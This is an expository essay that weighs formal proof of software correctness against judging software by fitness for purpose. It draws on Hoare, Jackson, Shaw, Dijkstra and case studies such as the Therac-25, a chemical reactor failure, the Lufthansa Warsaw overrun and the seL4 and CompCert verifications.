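# Fitness for purpose instead of formal correctness: deciding when software is good enough

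## What it means for software to be correct or fit for use

A program is correct if its behaviour in every case matches the description of what it must do. Fitness for purpose is a looser, broader measure of whether software is good enough for its intended use, in the setting where people will use it. Software often has both qualities, but it can have either without the other. A payroll program may follow its written rules exactly and still underpay people because the rules are last year's. A spreadsheet with a faulty formula may serve its owner well for years if she never relies on the result.

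Computer scientists have long treated correctness as the ideal, while engineers have kept releasing software that nobody has proved correct. Mary Shaw, a software engineering researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who favours fitness as the standard, calls this relation "complicated" in *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026). She describes a profession that has a deep urge to prove its software correct but knows from practice that it usually can't.

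### Specification, verification and validation

A specification is a statement of what a program must do, precise enough to check the program against. A specification for a sorting program might require only that the output be in ascending order. A program that returns an empty list for every input meets that condition. To rule it out, the specification must also require that the output contain every item of the input, the same number of times. Even a tiny specification can omit a requirement that everyone took for granted, and a program can then meet the specification but violate that requirement.

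Verification means checking software against its specification. Engineers do much of it by running tests and reading each other's code. Formal correctness is a mathematical proof that a program's code is consistent with its formal specification, which is written in a language with an exact mathematical meaning. The proof covers every input that the specification allows, whereas tests cover only the inputs someone tried. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1988), in *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*, called a program by itself "no more than half a conjecture". For Dijkstra, the specification is the other half, and the programmer's job is to prove the whole conjecture. He also wanted people to stop describing a program with one bug as almost correct, since in this sense a program is either correct or wrong.

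Kang and Shaw (2024), in *tl;dr*, point out that a formal proof of correctness shows only that the code and the formal specification agree. It can't show that the specification captures what the client had in mind, and it leaves out any property the specification language can't express. For example, a client may reasonably ask for a screen that operators find easy to learn, but few people would know how to write that in logic.

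Validation means checking that software serves the need that led someone to build it, for instance by questioning experts or watching people use it. Kang and Shaw often use the word more broadly, for all the checking that software gets before release, so their discussion of how much validation an application needs includes proofs and tests as well.

### The world and the machine

Needs arise among people and physical things, and code runs inside a computer. Shaw and Kang rely on the British software theorist Michael Jackson's account of how the two connect. Jackson (1995) named the two sides the world and the machine. Jackson (1997) treats them more fully in *The meaning of requirements*, where the machine is a general-purpose computer together with the software that turns it into a device for one job. The world, which he also calls the environment, is the part of reality where people will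 observe and judge the machine's effects. For a lift controller, the world includes the shaft, the motor, the doors, the buttons and the passengers.

The world and the machine interact only through what Jackson calls shared phenomena, which are events and states that belong to both. For example, switching on the lift motor is a shared event. When a passenger gets tired of waiting and walks away, that event belongs only to the world, and the machine receives no signal of it.

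Jackson uses this boundary to separate two words that people tend to run together. A requirement is a condition that the customer wants to hold in the world. A specification describes the machine's behaviour at the boundary, purely in terms of shared phenomena, so that a programmer can work from it without knowing anything more about lifts. Facts about the world that hold whatever the machine does connect the two. With E for those facts, S for the specification and R for the requirement, Jackson's condition for an adequate specification is

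E, S ⊢ R

The sign means that R follows by deduction from E and S, with no further knowledge of the world.

In his lift example, the customer wants the car to rise to a floor and stop there, but the machine can't control the car's position directly. It can only set the motor's direction, switch the motor on and off, and read a sensor at each floor. E includes the facts that the sensor is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inch above it, and that a rising car travels 8 more inches after the motor stops. So the specification can be to start the motor upwards, wait for the floor's sensor to come on, then switch the motor off. A rising car trips the sensor at 8.25 inches below the floor, travels 8 more inches and stops a quarter of an inch short. If the brake wears and the car travels 14 inches instead, the program still meets its specification, but the car stops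 nearly six inches above the floor, leaving passengers with a step.

Getting from R to S takes choices as well as deduction. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) works through the example of a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. One requirement is that nobody enters without paying, stated precisely as entries never exceeding coins. The control computer detects when someone inserts a coin or pushes the barrier, and it can lock or unlock the barrier, but it gets no signal when a visitor enters. It can't make anyone pay, so it has to prevent entry instead. It can do this by locking the barrier, because visitors must push the barrier before entering and can't push it when it's locked. The other requirement, that anyone who has paid may enter, is more than software can guarantee, because a queue or a police cordon might block the way. Jackson and Zave therefore weaken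 it to require only that the machine itself not prevent entry. They also ask whether the requirement is really about a turnstile. It might be about admitting visitors, or about the zoo's profits, and if it is about profits, the developers could recommend selling the land instead of installing a turnstile.

A chain of three links therefore runs from a human need to running code:

- Need to requirement: the requirement that people write down must express what they actually need.
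- Requirement to system specification: a machine that meets the specification must, given how the world really works, bring the requirement about.
- Specification to code: the code must behave as the specification demands.

Shaw splits the link between specification and code in two, because each module must match its own specification and the assembled system must match the system specification. In *Problem Structure and Dependable Architecture*, Jackson (2004) expects trouble along the same chain. Developers may satisfy a requirement that nobody wanted. They may rely on a property that the world lacks or specify the wrong behaviour at the boundary, either of which breaks the link between requirement and specification. Or they may make an error inside the machine. Jackson puts the Therac-25 in this last group. This radiotherapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses between 1985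 and 1987, and he attributes the failures to relatively straightforward programming errors.

Proof works best between specification and code because, as Jackson explains, engineers have built computers so that a formal description of their behaviour is reliable for practical purposes. There is no doubt, for example, about whether a user hit a particular key. Descriptions of the world lack this certainty. Even an ordinary word like "flight" can be unclear, since it may or may not include a cancelled one. People can also prove that a specification satisfies a requirement, written "E, S ⊢ R", but the result is only as good as E, which they have to establish by studying the world and talking to those who know it. The link from need to requirement cannot be proved because the need has no formal statement.

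### A reactor that overheated under working software

In 1986 Nancy Leveson, a software safety researcher, described a computer-controlled chemical reactor, a case that Shaw retells in simplified form. Sensors reported the reactor's temperature and pressure, and the computer controlled the intensity of the reaction by adjusting a valve that let in a small amount of catalyst. The requirement for anomalies was "If a fault occurs, leave all controlled variables as they were." The system engineers took "controlled variables" to mean properties of the process, such as temperature and pressure, but the programmers took the phrase to mean values that the software controlled, such as the valve setting. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened the valve, so the program left it open and the reactor overheated.

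The reactor needed to stay safe when something went wrong. The engineers understood the requirement as holding the temperature and pressure steady, which served that need reasonably well. But the programmers took the specification to mean that no output should change after a fault, so they wrote code that met the specification as they read it but not the engineers' requirement.

Formal verification would not have exposed the problem in this program. The team would have had to prove that every output keeps its last value after a fault, which is easy, and the proof would have been sound. Testing against the same specification would also have missed the problem, because a tester who saw the valve setting stay put would have recorded a pass. In Jackson's notation, the code satisfied S. But E included the fact that an open valve feeds the reaction, so E and S together implied a rising temperature,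 while R required a steady one. To hold the temperature steady, the controller would have had to move the valve, which it could not do under the programmers' reading.

A defender of formal methods can fairly answer that the case counts against a bad specification, not against proof. If someone had modelled the reactor and tried to prove that the temperature would hold, the attempt would have failed and exposed the problem. But that person would first have had to know that the requirement concerned temperature, which the programmers didn't know. Jackson's remedy is less ambitious. He asks developers to tie each basic term to something in the world that people can recognise without ambiguity. Doing this for "controlled variable" would probably have revealed the disagreement before anyone wrote code.

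The same link can break even when nobody has misread anything. Kang and Shaw cite Lufthansa Flight 2904, which overran a runway in 1993, killing 2 people and injuring 56. The software controlling the thrust reversers relied on an assumption about how fast the wheels turn when an aircraft is on the ground. The assumption failed because the wheels aquaplaned on the wet runway. The error was in E, a belief about the world that was usually true.

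### Stopping at good enough

Nobody can check every belief about the world, so at some point people stop checking. In his Nobel lecture, the economist Herbert Simon (1978) describes a sensible way to stop when a decision maker can't survey all the options or calculate where each would lead. The decision maker settles on how good an option must be, searches, and takes the first one that reaches that level. Simon called this satisficing. A house seller satisfices by setting a price in advance and accepting the first offer that meets it. Simon notes that people raise their aspirations where good options are plentiful and lower them where they are scarce. Shaw borrows the term for software developers, who in practice work until a result is good enough for the problem at hand and don't spend more pursuing a perfect one.

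Simon also held that people can satisfice by finding either the best solution for a simplified world or a satisfactory solution for a more realistic one, and that neither approach is better in general. A formal proof is much like the first approach, since it gives an exact answer about the simplified world that the specification describes. A trial with real users gives a rougher answer about conditions closer to the real world. On this view, a programmer who insists on proof is also satisficing, because the specification only approximates the real world.

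### Which link decides, and who decides

In a 1989 passage that Jackson quotes at length in *Engineering and Software Engineering*, Dijkstra proposed that the formal specification should act as a "firewall" between two concerns. The "pleasantness problem" is whether an engine that meets the specification is the engine we would like to have, and he left it to psychology and experiment. The "correctness problem" is how to design an engine that meets the specification, and he assigned it to symbol manipulation. Under this division, programmers have done their job when the code matches the specification, even if the reactor it controls then overheats because the specification was wrong.

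Jackson rejects the firewall. He argues that people judge a radiotherapy system by whether patients receive the prescribed doses in the prescribed places, which they can't learn by examining the software. In systems that act on the physical world, software and surroundings affect each other so closely that he thinks a formal specification cleanly separating the two is "simply impossible". He applies this argument even to a program that prints the first thousand primes, since its developer must know what a prime is. That example is weaker, because a developer who knows what primes are can define them exactly and prove a program against the definition. Jackson had been closer to Dijkstra's view in 1997, when he wrote that a specification lets programmers reason about their software without mentioning the world, at least in principle. His later objection is strongest for systems like the reactor,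 where the problem was what the specification omitted about the world.

Shaw agrees with Jackson's later view. She wants checking to extend from the implementation in the machine to the purpose in the world, with proof as one method among several. Formal correctness requires a complete proof, so the amount of checking is settled in advance. When the standard is fitness, someone has to decide how much confidence is enough, and Shaw gives that responsibility to developers. For each application, they must decide how sure they need to be of each important property, given how serious a failure would be and whether a person is likely to catch it.

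It isn't obvious that developers should decide how much checking is enough. Jackson and Zave treat the requirements as the customer's to determine, and a customer might expect the same say over the checking. Developers save money when they check less, and customers often can't tell how much checking they have paid for. Patients treated by a radiotherapy machine, or passengers on a plane landing on a wet runway, usually have no part in the decision.

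## The case for formal correctness as the standard

Requiring a proof that software is correct, rather than letting developers decide when it is good enough, could protect patients and passengers. Supporters of this standard argue that a program is a mathematical object, so people can work out how it behaves by reasoning about it. They add that testing can't provide enough confidence in the most dangerous systems, and that programmers have already proved an operating system kernel and a compiler correct.

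### Proving a three-line program

In 1969 the British computer scientist Tony Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, gave programmers a set of rules for such reasoning. Its central notation is what computer scientists now call a Hoare triple and usually write as

{P} C {Q}

C is a piece of code. The precondition P is a statement about the program's variables before C runs, and the postcondition Q is a statement about them afterwards. The triple means that if P is true when C starts, Q will be true when C finishes.

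For example, this program swaps the values of two variables without using a third:

a := a + b
b := a − b
a := a − b

The sign := means "work out the right-hand side and store the result in the variable on the left". If A and B stand for the starting values, whatever they are, the claim to prove is

{a = A and b = B} program {a = B and b = A}

Hoare's rule for an assignment runs backwards. To find what must be true before the line x := f, take what must be true after it and replace every x with f. Applying the rule three times, from the bottom up, gives the proof:

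- Last line: the program must end with a = B and b = A. This line stores a − b in a, so a − b = B and b = A must hold before it.
- Middle line: this line stores a − b in b. Replacing b gives a − (a − b) = B and a − b = A, which simplifies to b = B and a − b = A.
- First line: this line stores a + b in a. Replacing a gives b = B and (a + b) − b = A, which simplifies to b = B and a = A.

The last statement is the precondition. Hoare's rule of composition then joins the lines, because each line establishes the condition that the next line requires.

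The argument holds whatever numbers A and B are. A tester who tries 2 and 5 learns only that the program swaps 2 and 5. If each variable holds 32 bits, there are about 18 billion billion possible pairs, and a machine that tried a billion pairs a second would need about 585 years to try them all.

To prove that a program with a loop is correct, the person writing the proof must also find a loop invariant, a statement that every pass leaves true. Hoare's example divides x by y through repeated subtraction. It starts with a remainder r equal to x and a quotient q of 0. As long as r is at least y, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. The invariant is x = r + y × q, which stays true because each pass takes y away from r and adds y to y × q. When the loop stops, r is less than y, so r and q are the right remainder and quotient.

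Hoare acknowledged that his rules could not be used to prove that a program ever finishes. If y is 0, the division loop runs forever, and the triple is still true because it covers only runs that end. Later researchers added a rule for proving that a loop ends, which requires a quantity that shrinks on every pass and can't shrink forever.

The swap proof also assumes that (a + b) − b always equals a. Hoare illustrated the danger with a toy computer that has only the numbers 0 to 3. If a is 2 and b is 3, their sum is too big to store. If the computer's arithmetic wraps round from 3 to 0, the program still swaps them correctly. If the computer stores the largest number it has instead, the program ends with a = 3 and b = 0, and the 2 is lost. If it halts, the triple is still true but useless, because the program never finishes the swap. A proof holds only on machines that satisfy its axioms,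 so programmers have to know how their machine handles overflow.

### How long a test would have to run

Hoare contrasted proof with the usual practice of trying a program on a fairly wide variety of cases and then believing that it will always work. That belief is more reasonable for physical products than for software. Abramson and Pike (2011), in *When Formal Systems Kill*, use an aircraft wing to explain the difference. A designer can make the wing strong enough to bear one and a half times the expected load, and a small change to its shape has a fairly small effect. Changing a single bit in a program, however, can reverse what it does. Success on one input is therefore weak evidence that the program will work on the next, and programmers have no equivalent of the wing's extra strength.

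A tester can still estimate how often a program fails without examining its code. Suppose the program fails with probability p on each input, and the tester draws n inputs at random from those it will receive in use. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 3/n, this is close to e⁻³, or 5%, and for any larger p it is smaller. So after n trials without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure probability is below about 3/n. Three thousand trials without a failure support a claim of fewer than one failure per thousand inputs, but not a claim of fewer than one per million.

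Ladkin (2013) confirmed in *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, a discussion among safety engineers, that the same bound works for running time. To show that software fails less than once in a billion hours, a tester would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

The target that engineers most often quote for catastrophic failures in civil aircraft is one in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, defend this figure, though it may sound absurdly strict. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that just met the target would still have about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

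Also in 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a requirement ten times as strict, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, they calculated that a tester running one copy of such a system would wait 1.14 million years, on average, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the wait would still be 114 years.

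Butler and Finelli also examined shortcuts, such as fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating from the falling failure rate. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. But on that trend, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

Another shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the answer most versions give. If each of three versions failed once in a million runs, and they failed independently, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same parts of a problem. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they found far more shared failures than they would expect if the versions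 failed independently.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by asking what a reasonable observer should believe. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program, then watches it run for 1,000 hours without a failure, should give only even odds that it will run for another 1,000. To expect a million failure-free hours after such a test, the observer must have practically believed in them beforehand. A developer's track record adds little. Even if a method has succeeded on all ten previous projects, their formula gives only an 11 in 12 chance that it will succeed on the next.

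This case against testing is strongest at extreme levels of reliability. To support a claim of less than one failure in 10,000 hours, a tester needs 30,000 hours of testing without a failure, which a hundred machines can complete in under two weeks. Cheap computing has also raised the level of reliability that testing can support. A million simulated copies could in principle log three billion hours in about four months. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, warn that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test oracle, the means of judging each answer, is right.

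The limits of testing don't show that proof does better. Butler and Finelli accept that experiments can't compare methods at these levels, because the comparison would take the same impossible amount of testing. But proof supports a different kind of claim. Littlewood and Strigini distinguish evidence about how often a program fails from evidence that it has no faults. A program with no faults won't fail however long it runs, so a good reason to think it has none can justify a level of confidence that no feasible amount of testing could.

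### A kernel and a compiler

Hoare predicted in 1969 that proofs of substantial programs would stay rare until much more powerful techniques arrived. He also said that full assurance would require establishing the correctness of the program, the hardware, and the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions.

Forty years later, Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a proof of seL4, a microkernel with about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system, and because it has full control of the machine, a bug in it can undermine everything that runs on top. The team used a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of an argument, to show that the C code does only what an abstract specification allows. Among other things, this means the kernel can't crash or have buffer overflows, which attackers often exploit.

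Designing and writing the kernel took about 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20. About 9 of those 20 went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse, so the proof took five to nine times as much work as the kernel, depending on whether those 9 are counted. Klein and colleagues expected that proving a similar kernel correct would take only about 6 person-years. These figures date from before AI systems could write such proofs.

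The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache management and hardware were correct. Members of the group later checked the compiled machine code against the C, which removed the need to trust the compiler for the versions they covered. The kernel also suited formal proof because it was small and the team had designed it with proof in mind. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, argue that formal verification is manageable only when engineers design a system to suit it.

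The French computer scientist Xavier Leroy and his colleagues proved that CompCert, their compiler for C, produces machine code that behaves as the source code prescribes. In a 2011 study, Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested how much this proof helped in practice. They had built Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Csmith avoids everything that the C language leaves undefined, so each program has only one right result. They compiled each program with several compilers and settings, ran all the versions, and compared the number that each one printed at the end. If one version's number differed from the rest, its compiler had probably mistranslated the program.

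Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the most widely used compilers. Every compiler they tested sometimes crashed and sometimes silently produced wrong code. CompCert's bugs were in parts that its proof didn't cover. After its developers fixed them, Yang's team tested CompCert for about six years of processor time without finding another case of wrong code.

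The Csmith result is unusually direct evidence for proof. Littlewood and Strigini complained in the same year that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turns out to be false, and Csmith provided at least one such record. But it covers only one compiler, CompCert, which makes fewer of the elaborate optimisations where other compilers tend to go wrong, so some of its advantage may come from being simpler.

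### Errors that crash nothing

Kernels and compilers are unusual programs, but Mark Seemann, a software consultant, argued in March 2026 that correctness also matters in ordinary business software. He had asked a team that built management reports what would happen if a bug reached its users, and the team answered that they would fix it. When Seemann told the organisation's chief data architect, the architect was furious, because he had just had to explain to the board why the reports had double-counted one figure for months.

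The organisation used that figure to budget how many people it could accept into a programme. An error could lead it to turn people away needlessly or to take in more than it could serve. The team planned to fix bugs after release, which depended on someone noticing them. But the software never crashed or displayed an error message, so nobody had an obvious reason to look for a bug.

Seemann sees the same danger in software that calculates prices, taxes, pensions or doses of medicine. He also worries about security, because a single flaw can expose everyone's data, and tests that look only at a program's outputs are a poor way to show that no flaw exists. He thinks these kinds of software make up a substantial part of all software, though perhaps not a majority.

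Seemann argues for getting the right answer by whatever method. When he built a web shop with complicated discounts, a representative spent days going through the pricing code with him line by line, and neither of them wrote a formal proof. A proof would have caught the double counting only if someone had specified that each record counts once. That condition is easy to state, so calculations of this sort are better candidates for proof than most business software. Seemann also accepts his colleague Dan North's point that clients often don't know what they want, and that until they do, nobody can say what would be correct.

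### Duty and liability

If faulty software can kill people, and developers have a method that would prevent some of the faults, they may have a duty to use it. Abramson and Pike ask when that duty applies. They start from the idea that a computer carries out exact rules on symbols, so mathematics describes its operation more completely than it describes a car's. A proof about a computer system can give certainty if the specification is right and the assumptions about the system's surroundings hold, while testing an ordinary product can only make its safety probable. They conclude that software safety differs in kind from the safety of other products, and that society can't simply carry over its old expectations of manufacturers.

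They don't claim that developers must prove all software correct. By their account, most specialists in formal methods regard verification as good practice for systems that affect safety or security, and as a moral obligation only in a few cases. They also argue that if formal methods are best practice, an engineer who doesn't use them is negligent or incompetent. But most engineers lack the skill or time to use these methods, so it is hard to call them best practice.

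In *Appliances and Software*, Daniel Berry proposed in 2000 that the law should press software makers to improve their products. Over two years he had bought four household appliances and four software packages. All the appliances worked, although the video recorder needed a visit from a technician, but he never managed to run two of the software packages. Berry blamed the difference partly on warranties. In most of the United States and Canada, the law required appliance manufacturers to guarantee that their products were fit for purpose. Adobe's licence guaranteed only that its software would perform "substantially in accordance with the Documentation" for 90 days, offered a replacement or refund if it didn't, and disclaimed fitness for any particular purpose.

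Berry expected that if software companies had the same liability as appliance makers, courts would judge them by a standard of care, as they judge doctors. The standard would rise with the stakes. Inspection and basic testing would probably be enough for a solitaire game. Some systems on which lives depend would probably need model checking, in which a tool searches through the states that a system can reach, and possibly full verification. Berry's case for formal methods therefore rests on a legal duty to make software fit for its purpose, and he asks for proof only where that purpose requires it.

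He also has a partial answer to Abramson and Pike's dilemma. When barges towed by the tugboat T. J. Hooper sank in a storm, a court held the tug's operators liable because the tug had no working radio to receive weather reports, even though most boats at the time had none. A court can therefore expect a precaution before it becomes common. The comparison is limited, because the operators could buy a radio, while most software teams would have to find or train specialists.

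Berry's eight purchases are an anecdote, as he acknowledges, and later events gave his forecast little support. Abramson and Pike report that specialists had been predicting a wave of lawsuits for more than twenty years without seeing one. In *Retrospective*, Hoare (2009) recalls that he once shared the common belief that deaths and damages claims would persuade managers to use proof. Instead, managers tested harder after disasters such as the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, and he thought they could always defend themselves in court by showing that they had followed current practice.

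Financial losses did more to persuade companies. A division error found in Intel's Pentium chips in 1994 cost the company about half a billion dollars, and it then hired experts in formal methods. Hoare credits hackers with winning over the software industry, because they exploit flaws that no reasonable testing would have found.

### What the defenders concede

Looking back after forty years, Hoare also withdrew part of his original case. He had expected testing to become less effective as programs grew, which he now called "spectacularly wrong". He had come to think that tests work largely through their effect on programmers, by punishing lapses of concentration and driving careless people out of the profession. He regretted having set proof against testing when engineers need both. The American computer scientist Donald Knuth made a similar point when he warned readers about bugs in some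 of his code: "I have only proved it correct, not tried it."

Hoare also grants Kang and Shaw's point that a proof can't catch errors in the specification. Littlewood and Strigini add that people and proof tools make mistakes, and that someone who finds a mistake in a proof still doesn't know whether the software will fail often or hardly ever. They expected better techniques to make such mistakes much rarer, but were less hopeful about closing the gap Jackson describes between a formal description and the world.

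Pike found that three of the four basic assumptions contradicted one another in a published, formally verified theory of a class of communication protocols. Since any statement follows from a contradiction, the proofs built on these assumptions were worthless as they stood. Reviewers had read the work several times, and two or three dozen papers had cited it, but none of the reviewers or citing researchers had noticed the problem. Pike could find it because the author had published the full specifications. The underlying ideas were sound, and Pike and his colleagues soon repaired the theory.

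A specification takes as much care to write as a program does. Hoare's last concession is that engineers will sometimes decide that a specification would cost more than it is worth, and that testing will be adequate and cheaper. He hoped better tools would make such cases rarer, but he left the decision to the engineer.

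## The case for judging software by fitness for purpose

Hoare left engineers to decide when a specification is worth its cost, and Mary Shaw bases her case on that decision. She accepts that developers should prove the critical parts of critical systems correct. She thinks most other software only has to be good enough for its purpose, and that developers should work out how good that is.

### From proving programs to sufficient correctness

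Shaw came to this view after working on formal verification herself. In *AHA! Strategies for Gaining Insights into Software Design*, Shaw (2024) recalls that when she and her colleagues began constructing proofs, they spent about as much time debugging the specifications as the code. Around 1980 she also dismissed two models, one for predicting how long people take to use an interactive system and one for planning software projects, because she thought they were too simple to be correct. She says she had missed that they were accurate enough to be useful and simple enough to use.

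Shaw (2021) lists her changes of mind as heresies in the abstract of a keynote at a conference on the history of programming languages. She gave up on complete, formally verified specifications in the mid-1980s. In the mid-1990s she ranked cost-effectiveness above pure correctness, and around 2000 she concluded that most code "doesn't matter enough to need rigorous validation".

In 1996 Shaw argued that engineers know only part of what a software component does, and that they should record this partial knowledge in a "credential". In 2000 she introduced "sufficient correctness" for systems that occasionally misbehave in ways people will notice and survive. *Myths and Mythconceptions* (2021), the paper behind the keynote, calls correctness one of the profession's myths, by which Shaw means an ideal that is more incomplete than false. In a 2024 essay, she and Kang propose fitness for purpose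 as the better goal and extend the argument to generative AI. In her 2026 keynote she asks developers to set a level of confidence for each property that matters.

The argument has five premises: complete specifications are rare, a proof can't show that a specification is right, some properties are hard to state formally, components change, and proof often costs too much.

### Few programs have a complete specification

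Complete specifications are rare partly because nobody can list everything that matters. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) imagines ordering a refrigerator by written contract. The contract might require an inside temperature of 3 to 6 degrees, a volume of half a cubic metre and power use of no more than 200 watts. A cold plastic bag could meet those terms, so the buyer would have to add that the refrigerator must be sturdy, weigh less than a ton and not throw out projectiles when someone opens the door. The contract would also rule out a good refrigerator that was too warm because a toaster was running inside it. People can use such contracts because they read them with common sense, which the writer of a formal specification can't assume.

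Programmers run into the same problem. Shaw describes a project from the 1990s that tried to combine three reusable components. Each was written as if it controlled the main event loop, the part of a program that waits for something to happen and selects what to run next. The developers had documented their components in good faith, but it hadn't occurred to them to mention this assumption.

Another reason is that people often write software to find out what they want. As a summer student, the computer scientist Fred Brooks had to produce a report for a client. Every morning the client agreed that the latest sample was what he had asked for, then requested another revision. Brooks eventually realised that his most useful service was helping the client decide what he wanted. Scientists have a related difficulty. They simulate a rapidly rotating black hole because no formula gives the answer,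 so they have no formula to check the program against. Instead, they look over the results at each stage and carry on if the results seem plausible.

Shaw estimates that vernacular developers, who write software for their own work without professional training, outnumber professionals by at least ten to one and perhaps a hundred to one. Few of them write any specification.

This convincingly describes how people work, but it is an argument only against *complete* specifications. People could still prove single properties, even of exploratory programs. The physicist who can't say what the simulation should output, for example, can require that it never read past the end of its data, and someone could prove that it never does.

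### A proof cannot show that the specification is right

Smith gives an example of a program that is proved correct but gives a useless result. A programmer wants to split a number C into two factors and specifies that the program must produce A and B such that A × B = C. She writes the program, proves that it meets the specification and tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7. The program returns 1 and 14. She adds a requirement that neither factor be 1, but a new version could meet the revised specification and still return −1 and −14.

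Smith grants that trying to construct a proof often exposes such mistakes, because it forces people to state their assumptions. He worries more about things nobody thought of. On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland signalled a large Soviet missile attack after its radar picked up the rising moon. The people who met to assess the threat doubted it, partly because the system was new and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

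The designers had worked from a model of the world in which the moon sent back no signals. A formal specification would have used the same model, and a proof would only have shown that the program was consistent with that specification. Smith therefore wanted computer scientists to drop the word "correctness" and call what they prove "relative consistency".

A false assumption also contributed to the Lufthansa accident on a wet runway at Warsaw in 1993. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) explains that because the wheels were skidding instead of turning, the software treated the landing as a touch-and-go, in which an aircraft touches the runway and takes off again, and wouldn't let the pilot slow down. The report also lists the crash under "mode confusion", in which operators lose track of which mode an automated system is in. The accident can therefore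 be attributed to a mistaken belief about runways or to poor design for pilots, but under either explanation the code followed its specification.

According to Kang and Shaw, a National Academies study documented that bugs cause only 3% of software accidents, and that usability problems and poor understanding of requirements cause the rest. In that study, the National Research Council makes a narrower claim. It takes the 3% from a single earlier study of *fatal* accidents, cited from a 2001 book by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, and applies the figure only to failures caused by developers' mistakes. The council also warns that data on software failures are incomplete and unreliable.

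The figure can't show that verification matters little, either. Developers of software that can kill people usually test it heavily, so bugs may cause few deaths partly because developers have already removed so many. Security is another exception, according to the report itself, because the overwhelming majority of reported vulnerabilities are in the implementation, where proof works best. The 3% does support the more modest conclusion that, in the fatal accidents the study covered, most of the developers' mistakes were of kinds that checking code against its specification would have missed.

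### Some properties resist formal statement

Functional correctness concerns what a program computes. Users also care whether it is fast, secure, easy to use, and compatible with their other software. Shaw recalls that in the 1970s and 1980s, while her colleagues insisted on proof, the "specifications" of software products mostly described such properties, along with the hardware the product needed.

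This premise is true of some properties and false of others. Engineers can state an exact limit on response time or memory use, and can sometimes prove that a program stays within it. Usability is harder to specify. In Panama in 2001, radiotherapy patients received massive overdoses after therapists entered data in a form that the system should have rejected but accepted without a warning. The therapists later stood trial for criminal negligence. A formal rule could have required a warning for invalid data, but someone would first have had to observe how therapists entered data in practice.

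### Components change after the checking is done

Modern programs depend on operating systems, libraries, data and online services that other people control. In 2019 chemists learned that a widely used set of scripts gave correct results on Windows 10 and one version of macOS, but results that were off by nearly 1% on a later version of macOS and on Ubuntu Linux. This cast doubt on more than 150 published studies. The calculations depended on the order in which the scripts read a list of files, and the operating system determined that order. One of the people who wrote the scripts said that they had worked six years earlier and that the trouble began after operating systems changed.

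Data can cause the same trouble. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration file that caused outages on 8.5 million Windows computers, including some in hospitals, banks and airlines. In Shaw's paraphrase of CrowdStrike's first analysis, the company had validated its code in February and released only data that night.

Shaw uses both cases to argue that checking code is not enough, but a defender of proof could use them too. Anyone who tried to prove that the chemistry scripts always give the same answer would have needed to know the order of the files and found that nothing guaranteed it. A proof that CrowdStrike's code could read any file, however faulty, without crashing would have covered the new file. Writing a proof also means stating its assumptions, so engineers know what to recheck when something changes.

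The premise is stronger where nobody has written the assumptions down. Lewis Binns, who works on software that measures wafers in chip factories, told a 2026 conference about data that his component collected for internal use. When he changed the data, other teams complained because they relied on it without having told him. Even fixing a bug could cause errors, since teams that had compensated for it would now overcompensate. Cloud services are harder still, because their owners may change them at any time and users may never have had a specification.

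### Proof costs more than many uses justify

When Microsoft released Windows 2000, it reportedly had 63,000 "defects", including more than 21,000 "postponed" bugs. Shaw cites these numbers to show how far the market was from the ideal of verified software. Companies commonly graded their bugs by severity and released a product once only the milder ones remained.

The example shows that people will buy and use software with thousands of known faults. It doesn't show that Windows 2000 was fit for purpose, and there is some evidence that it wasn't secure enough. According to the National Research Council, its users experienced many security vulnerabilities, even though Microsoft spent millions of dollars on certification. For its successor, Windows Server 2003, Microsoft analysed likely threats during development and ran tools that search code for errors, and the rate of critical vulnerabilities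 fell by about half. So Microsoft could have made Windows 2000 considerably safer without proving it correct. Sufficient correctness allows for this criticism, since a product can fail to be good enough.

Shaw argues that developers shouldn't pay more for information about a program than that information is worth. An app that lists cinema times can fail far more often than a pacemaker before a proof of correctness is worth paying for.

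How much more a proof costs depends on how dependable customers want the software to be. The National Research Council argues that the cost of conventional testing and inspection can rise exponentially with dependability, while the cost of formal methods rises more slowly, so that past some point formal methods become cheaper. NASA's space shuttle software, which engineers checked with exceptional care, cost roughly $1,000 a line. The British company Praxis used formal methods on some systems and achieved similarly low defect rates at not much more than the usual cost, although the Council was unsure how widely others could repeat this. The premise therefore holds for the cinema app but may fail for the pacemaker. These figures all predate AI systems that can write proofs.

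### Older attacks on program verification

Other critics had attacked program verification well before Shaw's papers. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that it was "bound to fail" because its supporters had misunderstood mathematics. The supporters hoped that long formal deductions would make programs as trustworthy as theorems, but mathematicians hardly ever write such deductions. A mathematician explains a proof to colleagues, who look for flaws in it. If it survives, others restate it, generalise it and use it in their own work, and confidence in the theorem grows.

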